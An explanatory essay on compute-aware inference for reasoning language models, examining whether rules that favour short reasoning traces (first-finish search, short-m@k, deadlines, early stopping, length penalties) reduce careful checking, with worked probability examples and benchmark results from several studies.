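# Pressure toward short reasoning when language models are rewarded for finishing early

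## Reasoning traces, their cost, and the argument to be tested

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working, including false starts and repeated checks, a reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much writing a trace helps on hard problems in mathematics and programming. It is also slow and expensive, and Zhu and Li (2025) point out in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* that the models write long traces even for trivial questions. Engineers have therefore tried to get answers sooner by running several attempts and keeping whichever ends first, cutting the reasoning off at a limit, stopping it once the answer looks settled, or turning down the amount of reasoning. All of these methods favour short traces. The worry is that some traces are short because they lack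 a check or an admission of doubt, and that this loss is greatest on questions where a wrong answer does harm.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes the loop that generates them. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a trace has just reached "so x = 7", and the model gives a 60% probability to a token that moves on to the answer and 20% to one that starts a check of the arithmetic. Sampling can continue the trace either way. Each later token depends on the text before it, so two traces that differ by a single word can go on to use different methods and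 reach different answers.

A trace ends when the model samples a special end token, which has a probability at each step like any other token. The length of the trace is therefore random, as is the answer.

A model's reasoning traces for the same question can vary widely in length. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 traces per question from each of several models, including R1-32B, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a randomly chosen R1-32B trace averaged 9,614 tokens. The shortest of the 20 traces for each problem averaged 4,562 tokens and the longest 17,689, nearly four times as many. These figures exclude traces that had not ended by the 32,768-token limit, so the full spread is wider.

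### What the tokens cost

Developers sell access to their models by the token. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although the customer cannot read them, and says a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. At that output price, a trace of 4,562 tokens costs 18 cents and one of 17,689 tokens costs 71 cents. A firm with a million such questions a day would pay about $180,000 a day for the shorter traces and $710,000 for the longer ones. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats the cost of a request as a random quantity because the hidden trace varies from one call to the next, so the customer cannot know the bill in advance.

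Long reasoning traces also take more time. A model needs each token before it can start on the next, so a trace of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 consecutive steps, no matter how many chips the operator has. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) calculates the speed of a 70-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The chip must read the whole model from memory for each token, which takes about 21 milliseconds and allows at most 48 tokens a second. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) puts an ordinary chat reply at about 500 tokens and notes that reasoning traces can exceed 10,000. At 21 milliseconds per token, the chat reply takes about ten seconds and a 10,000-token trace takes about three and a half minutes.

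Delay matters more when a person is waiting for the response than when a batch job runs overnight. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, observe that a person at a screen wants a response within seconds, but with a reasoning model must wait through the trace before seeing the first word. Some customers will pay to wait less, and Anthropic sells a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as fast for double the price.

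When a system runs several traces in parallel, the money it costs and the delay before it answers depend on different token counts. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) separates total tokens from sequential tokens. Total tokens are summed over all the traces and measure the computing work. Sequential tokens must be generated one after another before the answer is ready, so they set the shortest possible delay. If four traces have 5,000, 9,000, 10,000 and 18,000 tokens, a system that waits for all of them uses 42,000 total tokens and 18,000 sequential tokens, the length of the longest trace. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures delay in much the same way, by the longest chain of tokens in a run, and reports that this measure follows clock time well when the traces actually run in parallel.

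The usual reason to run several traces is majority voting. The system samples them independently, lets each one finish and returns the most common answer. One trace may go wrong by chance, but several are less likely to go wrong in the same way. Voting is slow because it waits for the longest trace. It also needs answers that a program can compare, which is harder for a page of advice than for a number.

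Much of the research on trace length uses two benchmarks with easily compared answers. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Both are scored on the final answer alone, so a model gains nothing by saying it is unsure.

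### Four ways to spend less

Compute-aware inference means running a trained model in a way that penalizes the use of tokens or time when deciding which answer to return or when to stop. It has four main forms.

The first-finish rule samples several traces in parallel and returns the answer of whichever one ends first. *First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to voting that uses less compute. With the four traces above, all four stop at 5,000 tokens, which cuts sequential tokens from 18,000 to 5,000 and total tokens from 42,000 to 20,000. The rule also works where voting cannot, because it doesn't need to compare answers. Hassid and colleagues proposed a similar but more cautious rule, short-m@k, which starts k traces, waits until m of them have finished and takes a majority vote among those m.

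A system can instead set a deadline and cut off the reasoning trace when the model reaches it. OpenAI lets developers cap the tokens in a response, including reasoning tokens. A request that reaches the cap while the model is still reasoning may return no visible answer, though the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. Alternatively, the system can make the model answer from its unfinished reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) studies this approach with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and keeps the model's natural answer whenever it finished within the budget.

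More elaborate methods monitor the trace and stop it when the model seems confident. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts these methods share. At chosen checkpoints, a verifier estimates whether the reasoning so far is enough to answer from. It may use the probability the model assigns to the tokens it generates, or the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. It may also prompt the model for a provisional answer and check whether that answer has stopped changing. A stopping rule turns the estimate into a decision to continue or stop. To stop, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

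A worked case in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) shows what such a method has to go on. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reasoned for 1,060 tokens. The researchers took copies of the unfinished trace at seven points and made the model answer from each:

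| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model reached the right answer by token 512 and used the second half of the trace to confirm it, which is the waste these methods are meant to remove. But a rule that stopped as soon as two answers in a row agreed would have stopped at token 128 and returned the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's age today. A rule that required three matching answers in a row would have run to token 1,024 and saved almost no tokens.

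The last form is the effort setting, a control for how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page in its developer documentation, lists five levels from low to max and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower level, Claude still reasons about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would at a higher level. The price per token stays the same, but OpenAI explains in its rate card that higher effort can change the total cost because it changes how many tokens the model uses.

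Training can also create pressure toward shorter traces. Zhu and Li divide the methods for shortening traces into those that leave the model unchanged and those that retrain it. A developer who retrains a model can, for example, add a length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer traces. *Concise-9B* (2026) presents a model trained to reason more briefly. Users of such a model get shorter traces without setting a limit.

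### The argument

The worry about careful reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Compute-aware rules return shorter traces than the model would on average produce.
2. On some questions, the shorter traces are less often right.
3. The traces that the rules pass over contain more checking and more hedging, which here means stating doubt, conditions or alternatives.
4. On safety-relevant questions, where a wrong or overconfident answer can hurt someone, less deliberation gives worse answers.
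5. The rules act alike on all questions, whatever their difficulty and whatever is at stake.

If all five hold, the rules disfavour careful reasoning where it matters most.

The argument can fail if any of its premises is false. If shorter traces were right at least as often as longer ones on every question, discarding the longer ones would not reduce accuracy, and the only remaining concern would be lost warnings. If longer traces were long because they repeated the same reasoning, a rule that passed over them would be removing padding. If the rules gave more time to the questions that need it, the harm could stay small even if the other premises held.

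Accuracy has to be compared among traces for the same question. Comparing across questions would mix the effects of length and difficulty, and could make long traces look worse merely because they came from hard questions.

The claim that the rules act alike on all questions fits some forms of compute-aware inference better than others. A fixed deadline sets the same limit for a multiplication as for a question about a drug overdose. A method that checks for a settled answer adapts to the question, as does a model at a low effort setting, which keeps reasoning about problems it finds difficult. But a question's difficulty is distinct from its stakes. Whether two common medicines are safe together may look like an easy question, and a rule that responds only to difficulty would give it little time.

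A trace can also be short because the model finished early or because the software cut it off. The first-finish rule returns a finished trace, perhaps one in which the model found a quick route. A deadline may cut off a trace of the same length just before the model would have caught a mistake. An experiment that cuts traces short therefore cannot show what happens when a system picks the shortest complete trace. Nor can one that lowers the effort setting, because that changes how the model reasons from the first token.

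## What returning the first finisher does to the pool of traces

Premise 1 follows arithmetically for the first-finish rule, because the shortest of several traces is shorter than the average unless they all have the same length. The difference depends on how many traces the system starts and how widely their lengths vary. The rule may also change the share of correct or hedged answers, depending on how correctness and hedging correlate with length for the given question.

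### The two algorithms

First Finish Search begins with n copies of the same prompt. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues call synchronous, one model handles all the copies together, in rounds:

1. The software runs the model once on all n unfinished traces.
2. It samples one new token for each trace.
3. If one of the new tokens is the end token, it returns that trace and discards the others. If not, it starts another round.

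If no trace ends before the length limit, the software returns the first one on its list, unfinished. The sampling has to be random, because a model that always took the most probable token would write the same trace n times. In an asynchronous version, the traces run as separate jobs, perhaps on different machines, and the first job to end interrupts the rest. The order then depends on elapsed time, so a longer trace on a faster machine can finish first.

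The other algorithm, short-m@k, takes a vote among the answers from the first m of k traces to finish. If the vote is tied, it returns the tied answer that has the shortest trace. Setting m = 2 is therefore pointless, because whether the two traces agree or tie, the system returns the first finisher's answer, but later than it would with m = 1. With m = 3, the result differs from the first finisher's answer only when the second and third traces agree with each other and not with the first. Hassid and colleagues concentrate on m = 3 and m = 1, the latter of which is almost the same as First Finish Search.

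First Finish Search waits for the whole output, including the final answer, while short-m@k waits only for the end of the reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues treat this difference as a detail, since the answer is usually short compared with the reasoning. That is fair for a three-digit competition answer. On a medical question, however, a paragraph of warnings in the final answer would delay a trace under First Finish Search but not under short-m@k.

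Neither rule requires parallel computing. Hassid and colleagues also run short-m@k one trace at a time, cutting off each trace once it is longer than all of the m shortest finished so far. Take m = 1 and four traces that would be 9,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 18,000 tokens long, in that order. The first two finish, and the software cuts off the other two at 5,000. The sequential version returns the same trace as the parallel one, but after 24,000 sequential tokens instead of 5,000.

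### How short the first finisher is

Let F(x) be the probability that a single trace has length x or less, and f(x) the corresponding density. The first of n finishers is longer than x only if all n traces are, and since the software samples them independently, this has probability (1 − F(x))^n. The first finisher therefore has length x or less with probability 1 − (1 − F(x))^n. Differentiating gives the density of its length:

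n · f(x) · (1 − F(x))^(n−1)

The factor n is there because any of the n traces can finish first. The first to finish has length x, and the other n − 1 are all longer. *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the general formula for the m-th finisher to analyse SART, a serving system that starts more traces than it needs and stops once enough have finished.

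Dividing this density by f(x) gives n(1 − F(x))^(n−1), the factor by which the rule multiplies the chance of returning a trace of length x. With four traces, the factor is 4 for the shortest possible trace, 0.5 for one of median length and 0.004 for one longer than 90% of the pool. The shortest 37% of traces become more likely to be returned, and the rest less likely. On average, the first of four finishers is at the 20th percentile of length, and the first of nine is at the 10th. These figures don't depend on the shape of the length distribution.

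Converting percentiles into tokens does require a shape. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the lengths of traces for one question follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For large n, the expected length of the first finisher is then about μ − σ√(2 ln n), and that of the last finisher about μ + σ√(2 ln n). At the values of n that people actually use, the approximation exaggerates the effect. The exact expected lengths under the same assumption, measured from the mean, are:

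| Traces started | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finisher | −0.85σ | −1.16σ | −1.49σ | −1.87σ |
| Third finisher | +0.85σ | 0 | −0.57σ | −1.13σ |
| Last finisher | +0.85σ | +1.16σ | +1.49σ | +1.87σ |
| Approximation for the first | −1.48σ | −1.79σ | −2.10σ | −2.45σ |

When a system returns the first trace to finish, the delay falls as n grows, because an extra trace might finish before the others and can't hold up the first finisher. Majority voting waits for the last trace, so an extra trace can lengthen the delay but never shorten it. Short-3@k waits for the third trace to finish. With three traces it is as slow as majority voting, with five it takes as long on average as a single trace, and with more than five it is faster than a single trace.

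Agarwal and colleagues measured this with four traces per question on R1-32B. A single trace averaged 11,400 tokens, the first finisher 7,800 and the last 15,700. Across all four traces, the first-finish rule used 31,300 tokens and voting used 45,800. Compared with a single trace, the first-finish rule cuts the delay by about a third but uses 2.7 times as many tokens.

On a busy server, even that gain can shrink. Wang and colleagues point out that extra traces occupy memory, so the server handles fewer requests at once and the others wait in a queue. SART addresses this by scoring unfinished traces with a second model and dropping those with low scores, so it does not select on length alone.

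The evidence for the normal distribution is weak. Agarwal and colleagues drew eight traces for each AIME 2024 problem, and for most problems a standard test did not reject normality. But eight traces are too few to reveal any but a large departure from it, and they also note that the distributions have heavy tails beyond moderate lengths. The 20-trace samples of Hassid and colleagues also look skewed. For R1-32B on AIME 2024, the shortest trace was on average about 5,100 tokens below a random one and the longest about 8,100 above it, whereas a normal distribution would make the two gaps equal. The approximation also fails for large n. With the σ of about 3,500 implied by the R1-32B figures, it predicts that the first finisher among around 200 traces will have length zero.

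Losing some of the long traces does no harm. Hassid and colleagues observe that traces that hit the length limit are often stuck in an endless loop, and the first-finish rule discards these as long as another trace finishes.

Other forms of compute-aware inference satisfy premise 1 in different ways. Deadlines and confidence-based stopping cut traces short one at a time, so the average length falls whenever they cut any. The multiplier above doesn't apply to them because they don't compare traces with each other. The effect of the effort setting can't be derived by arithmetic, because how much it shortens traces depends on how the developer trained the model to respond to it.

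### Traits that go with length

In the philosophy of biology, Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes selection for a trait, which requires that the trait cause the success, from selection of whatever comes along with it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts survive because of the pumping, there is selection for pumping, but thumping becomes just as common. Sober also gives the example of a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red, only red marbles come through, though a round green one would also pass.

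The first-finish rule selects traces for ending early, regardless of whether they contain a check. It would return a very careful trace if that trace were the shortest. But checking takes tokens, and if the traces that contain checks are mostly the longer ones, the rule will mostly return traces without checks.

Suppose 20% of a model's traces on a question quickly reach the same wrong answer, and the other 80% slowly reach the right one. Every quick trace ends before every slow one. A system that samples a single trace is wrong 20% of the time.

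Now let the system start nine traces. The first finisher is slow only if all nine are slow, which has probability 0.8^9, or about 13%. The first-finish rule therefore returns the wrong answer about 87% of the time. Under short-3@9 the wrong answer wins if at least two of the first three finishers are quick, and this happens whenever at least two of the nine are. The chance of no quick trace is 13.4% and the chance of exactly one is 9 × 0.2 × 0.8^8, or 30.2%, which leaves 56%. Majority voting over all nine goes wrong only if five or more are quick, about 2% of the time. The chance of a wrong answer changes with the number of traces as follows:

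| Traces started | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-finish rule | 20% | 49% | 67% | 87% | 99% |
| short-3@k | – | 10% | 26% | 56% | 93% |
| Majority voting | 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% | under 1% |

Under the first-finish rule, sampling more traces makes the answers worse. Taking a vote among the first three traces to finish helps at first, but it helps less as the pool grows, because those three are increasingly short. Including more traces in the vote restores some of the benefit. With short-5@9, which uses the first five of nine traces, the answer would be wrong 26% of the time.

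If the labels are swapped, the quick 20% of traces reach the right answer by a shortcut, and the slow 80% all make the same mistake. The first-finish rule is then right 87% of the time, short-3@9 56%, and majority voting only 2%, although a single trace is right 20% of the time. If the slow traces all made different mistakes, short-3@9 would also reach 87%, because one right answer and two different wrong ones would tie, and the tie goes to the shortest trace, which is correct. Real models can resemble either case, though on competition mathematics both Agarwal and colleagues and Hassid and colleagues mostly found a milder version of this second case.

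If a share q of traces has some trait, its share among returned traces is at most 1 − (1 − q)^n, the probability that at least one of the n traces has it. With nine samples, a trait found in 1% of traces can appear in at most about 8.6% of returned traces. The share reaches this limit only if traces with the trait always finish before those without it. The effect is weaker when their finishing times overlap. Suppose 20% of traces are careless and are spread evenly across the shorter half of the pool, where they make up 40%. The first of nine traces to finish is then careless about 40% of the time, and starting a thousand traces would not raise that share.

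As n grows, the proportion of first finishers with a given trait approaches the proportion among the very shortest traces. The average relation between length and hedging can therefore mislead. Even if longer traces generally hedge more, a large n would favour abstention if the model declines to answer in the very shortest traces.

For any n, returning the first finisher changes a trait's share by the trait's covariance with the multiplier n(1 − F(x))^(n−1), computed over the traces for one question. If carelessness is equally common at every length, this covariance is zero and the share of careless traces does not change.

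### Selection pressure with and without training

The first-finish rule is a special case of best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Here the score is negative length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the multiplier for any score, and substituting negative length gives the expression above.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, limit how far best-of-n sampling can move outputs away from the model's own distribution. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. The divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four samples and 1.31 for nine. Engineers prefer a small divergence, as a sign that the model keeps its abilities.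 But the divergence describes the pool as a whole, and in the nine-trace example it stays within the bound while the error rate rises from 20% to 87%.

Returning the first finisher doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. However many questions the system answers this way, if the operator goes back to one trace per question, the quick traces are again 20% of what users see. In this setting, "selection pressure" means the multiplier n(1 − F(x))^(n−1), which applies once to each pool of traces and does not build up from one pool to the next.

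Training changes the parameters, so some outputs become more likely the next time the model runs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the effect with the Price equation, which biologists use for the change in a trait between generations. Let s be an output's score for some trait, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

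change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω · Δs

The last term covers changes in how a given output scores on a trait. It is zero for a trait of the text, because a hedged trace is hedged whichever version of the model wrote it. The remaining term is a covariance of the same form as before, with ω in place of the multiplier. This covariance is the selection pressure on the trait at each training step.

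Training can change how common a trait is even when the reward doesn't measure that trait. Soubki and colleagues trained a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each, and rewarded only quality. A trait they had set up to correlate with quality became more common, and one that correlated with poor quality became rarer.

Training differs in that each step starts from the result of the last. As an idealization, suppose a developer draws two traces at a time, keeps the shorter, and retrains the model until it exactly reproduces the distribution of the kept traces. In the example above, the share of quick traces rises from 20% to 36% in the first round, then to 59%, 83% and 97% in the next three. Four rounds have the same effect as returning the first of 16 traces to finish, but the retrained model writes quick traces even when it runs only once. Real training is far less exact.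 When Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest of ten traces, its reasoning in mathematics was only 6% shorter than after fine-tuning on randomly chosen traces.

The first-finish rule selects a finished trace, whereas *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting among patterns of computation inside the model, which gain or lose influence over its behaviour. The essay's author agrees in the comments that a length penalty exerts this kind of selection pressure. A penalty that weakened a habit of checking arithmetic could therefore affect answers to questions that were never in the training set, even when the user is willing to wait.

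## When shorter traces are more often right

Premise 2 requires questions on which shorter traces are less often right. But on mathematics and science benchmarks, researchers have mostly found that shorter traces are more often right. Some of the evidence exaggerates the effect because it mixes easy questions with hard ones, but the pattern remains when researchers compare traces for the same question.

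### Length across questions and within them

Across a whole benchmark, wrong traces are usually much longer than right ones. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models on each of four benchmarks and found that the median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how well length predicts correctness. In the strongest case, a randomly chosen correct response was shorter than a randomly chosen incorrect one 96.5% of the time.

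A between-question correlation like this can arise even if length and correctness are unrelated among the traces for each question. Suppose a model spends 5,000 tokens on every easy question and gets 95% of them right, and spends 16,000 tokens on every hard question and gets 20% right. If there are as many easy questions as hard ones, its correct traces average 6,900 tokens and its incorrect ones 15,400. But choosing the shortest trace for a question would not improve accuracy, because all the traces for that question are equally long.

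A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones across a benchmark may not help much in choosing among answers to one question. Althoubi tried seven methods that weight votes by signs of confidence, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain majority voting.

Hassid and colleagues reduced the mixing by sorting the questions into thirds according to each model's success rate. The table gives the average length of correct and incorrect traces on the mathematics benchmarks, in thousands of tokens:

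| Model | Easy: correct / incorrect | Medium: correct / incorrect | Hard: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 5.3 / 11.1 | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 |
| R1-32B | 4.9 / 13.7 | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 / none | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 |
| R1-670B | 13.0 / none | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 |

The models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hard third as on the easy third. Within each third, correct traces were still shorter than incorrect ones wherever a model made any mistakes, except on the hard third of GPQA Diamond, where correct traces were at least as long. The split only partly controls for difficulty, because questions within a third still vary in how hard they are.

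### The shortest of 20 traces

Another of their comparisons removes difficulty altogether. For each question, Hassid and colleagues took the shortest of the 20 traces, a random one and the longest, so every question counts equally in all three groups. The models were R1-32B, the full 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and LN-Super-49B, which Nvidia built from Meta's Llama. Three of the benchmarks were sets of 30 competition problems, two from AIME and one from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the shortest, random and longest traces, in that order:

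| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 76.7 / 58.8 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 51.3 / 30.0 | 46.7 / 33.0 / 23.3 | 69.1 / 65.1 / 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 80.0 / 71.8 / 53.3 | 63.3 / 56.4 / 36.7 | 36.7 / 38.3 / 23.3 | 64.7 / 62.5 / 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7 / 82.0 / 70.0 | 66.7 / 72.3 / 63.3 | 60.0 / 52.5 / 36.7 | 64.7 / 63.7 / 54.5 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 / 83.8 / 70.0 | 83.3 / 82.5 / 66.7 | 83.3 / 68.2 / 40.0 | 75.8 / 76.2 / 63.1 |

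The longest trace did worse than a random one in all 16 cases, and the shortest did better than a random one in 12. In mathematics, the longest trace averaged 17 points below a random one, and the shortest averaged 7 points above it. On GPQA Diamond, the gaps were 9 points and 2 points. An unusually long trace is therefore stronger evidence of error than an unusually short one is of success, although models that already score above 80% have less room to rise than to fall.

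Choosing the shortest trace was less accurate than choosing a random one for R1-32B on HMMT, for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, and for R1-670B on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. The largest deficit, 5.6 points for QwQ-32B, is fewer than two problems out of 30, and the other three are under two points. But the gains also come from few problems. R1-670B's largest gain, 15 points on HMMT, is four or five problems.

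In the earlier example, where a fifth of the traces were quick and careless, starting more traces made the first finisher worse. But when Hassid and colleagues increased the number of traces from one to ten, the first finisher's accuracy generally rose, with a small decline only for QwQ-32B. Majority voting still became more accurate than the first finisher in three of the four models as the number of traces grew, but short-3@k did better than voting for almost every model and number of traces.

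### Other models and larger samples

Agarwal and colleagues found that taking the first trace to finish helped DeepSeek-R1 the most. Averaged over three sets of AIME problems, a single trace was right 67% of the time, while the first of four to finish was right 82% of the time and the last 61%. A majority vote was right 74% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, taking the first to finish raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 74.2%.

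Results for their other three reasoning models are less clear. The first trace to finish was never noticeably worse than a single trace, but it beat majority voting in only four of 12 comparisons. With Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the last trace to finish did at least as well as the first on all four benchmarks. On the first AIME paper of 2025, the last scored 80.0% and the first 66.7%, a difference of two problems out of 15.

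Samples this small make individual results unreliable. In *The Virtues of Brevity*, Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) sampled five traces for each of 400 AIME questions. Choosing the shortest trace raised accuracy from 85.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek-R1, from 81.0% to 85.2% for Grok-3-mini, and from 89.5% to 92.5% for Qwen3-32B. Voting was better for all three, but by one point at most. The questions came from competitions going back to 1983, so the models may have seen many of them in training. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where voting is impossible, choosing the shortest trace changed accuracy by +2.7, −0.3 and +0.9 points.

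Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled 128 traces per problem, enough to plot accuracy against length for a single problem. The smaller studies had too few traces per problem to do this. The traces came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 40 competition problems and from the small reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B on AIME 2025. Longer traces were less accurate, both across each benchmark and within individual problems of varying difficulty.

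Shorter traces are not always more accurate. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied three Qwen3 models on easier mathematics. They measured how many standard deviations each trace's length was from the mean length of correct traces for the same question. On questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that mean and fell when traces were much longer or much shorter. Length hardly mattered on easier questions, and accuracy was low at every length on harder ones.

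If there is such a peak, a system that starts enough traces will eventually return ones that are too short. But the method may create some of the peak, because it calculates the mean and standard deviation from the correct traces. When a question has only a few correct traces, those traces can't lie far from the mean, but incorrect ones can.

### The chance that a short trace is right

Agarwal and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to go from the lengths of correct and incorrect traces to the chance that a trace of a given length is correct. They assume that the lengths of correct traces follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of incorrect traces another with μ₂ and σ₂. If a share α of all traces are correct, then a trace of length x is correct with probability

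1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · (σ₁/σ₂) · exp(−½ [((x − μ₂)/σ₂)² − ((x − μ₁)/σ₁)²]))

The term added to 1 in the denominator is the odds that the trace is wrong. It equals the odds for any trace, (1 − α)/α, multiplied by how common the length x is among incorrect traces compared with correct ones.

Because the first-finish rule favours short traces, they evaluate the formula as x approaches zero. For R1-32B, they estimate that correct traces average 7,200 tokens with a standard deviation of 4,800, and incorrect traces average 15,400 with a standard deviation of 6,000. The exponential is then 0.114 and σ₁/σ₂ is 0.8, so their product is 0.091. If half of all traces are right, the formula gives a probability of correctness of 1/(1 + 0.091), or 92%. If only a tenth are right, the odds of error are nine times as high, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.091), or 55%.

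No trace has zero tokens. At 4,600 tokens, about the average length of the shortest of 20 traces on AIME 2024, the probabilities are 85% and 38%.

A more serious problem is that the estimated lengths pool easy and hard AIME questions. A short trace is likely to be right partly because it probably answers an easy question. The imaginary model described earlier averaged 6,900 tokens for correct traces and 15,400 for incorrect ones, almost the same as the estimates for R1-32B, but choosing its shortest trace gained nothing.

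The pooled lengths are especially misleading for hard questions. In the hard third of the mathematics problems, Hassid and colleagues found that R1-32B's correct traces averaged 14,400 tokens and its incorrect ones 15,800, a gap of 1,400 compared with 8,200 in the pooled lengths. Suppose a tenth of the traces are right, and the lengths of correct and incorrect traces each have a standard deviation of 3,500 tokens, roughly what the spread between first and last finishers implied for this model. A trace one standard deviation shorter than average is then right about 13% of the time, which is above the 10% average but far below 55%.

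The formula can predict a gain that does not appear, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training for long reasoning. The model's correct traces averaged 2,200 tokens and its incorrect ones 4,500. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if half of all traces are right, a very short one has a 66% chance of being right. In the experiment, returning the first trace to finish lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 50.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 30.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, though it did better than a single trace on the two smaller AIME sets.

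### Why wrong traces run long

A trace can become long because the model tries an approach, abandons it and tries another. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured this with the failed-step fraction, the share of a trace's steps that belong to approaches the model later abandons. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the failed approaches. If five of a trace's 20 steps belong to an abandoned approach, its failed-step fraction is 25%. The measure does not depend on the final answer, so a trace with no failed steps can still reach a wrong one.

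The study covered ten reasoning models, with 16 traces per question on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. To remove differences between questions, the researchers used question fixed effects, subtracting each question's average trace length from the length of each of its traces, doing the same with correctness, and correlating the differences. If a question's traces average 10,000 characters and half are right, a correct trace of 8,000 characters enters the calculation as −2,000 and +0.5.

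After this adjustment, longer traces were less accurate for most of the models on both benchmarks. In mathematics, this pattern was most consistent on the harder problems, while on easier ones some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. The failed-step fraction predicted accuracy better than length did. A higher fraction was associated with lower accuracy in all ten models on both benchmarks.

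Feng and colleagues then used each measure to choose among 64 traces per question. Choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Choosing the shortest gave smaller gains for most models and did not help OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These results show only that the failed-step fraction is a useful marker of correct traces, although Feng and colleagues describe them as causal evidence. Selecting a trace doesn't change it, so the experiment can't show whether failed steps cause wrong answers. This method also takes more time and compute than the first-finish rule, because every trace has to finish before a second model can read it.

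Their editing experiment is a better test of cause. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and located the first and last failed attempts in each. They then had the model continue from three versions of the unfinished trace: one that kept the failed attempt, one that removed it and one that replaced it with a short summary. With eight continuations each, the percentages of correct answers were:

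| Model and attempt edited | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing a failed attempt helped in all four cases, by 8 to 14 points, so an abandoned attempt left in the text evidently continues to influence what follows. In three of the cases, replacing the attempt with a summary brought most of the benefit, so the harm seems to come less from mentioning the failed idea than from working it out at length. Most continuations were still wrong after the edit, so the failed attempts account for only part of the errors.

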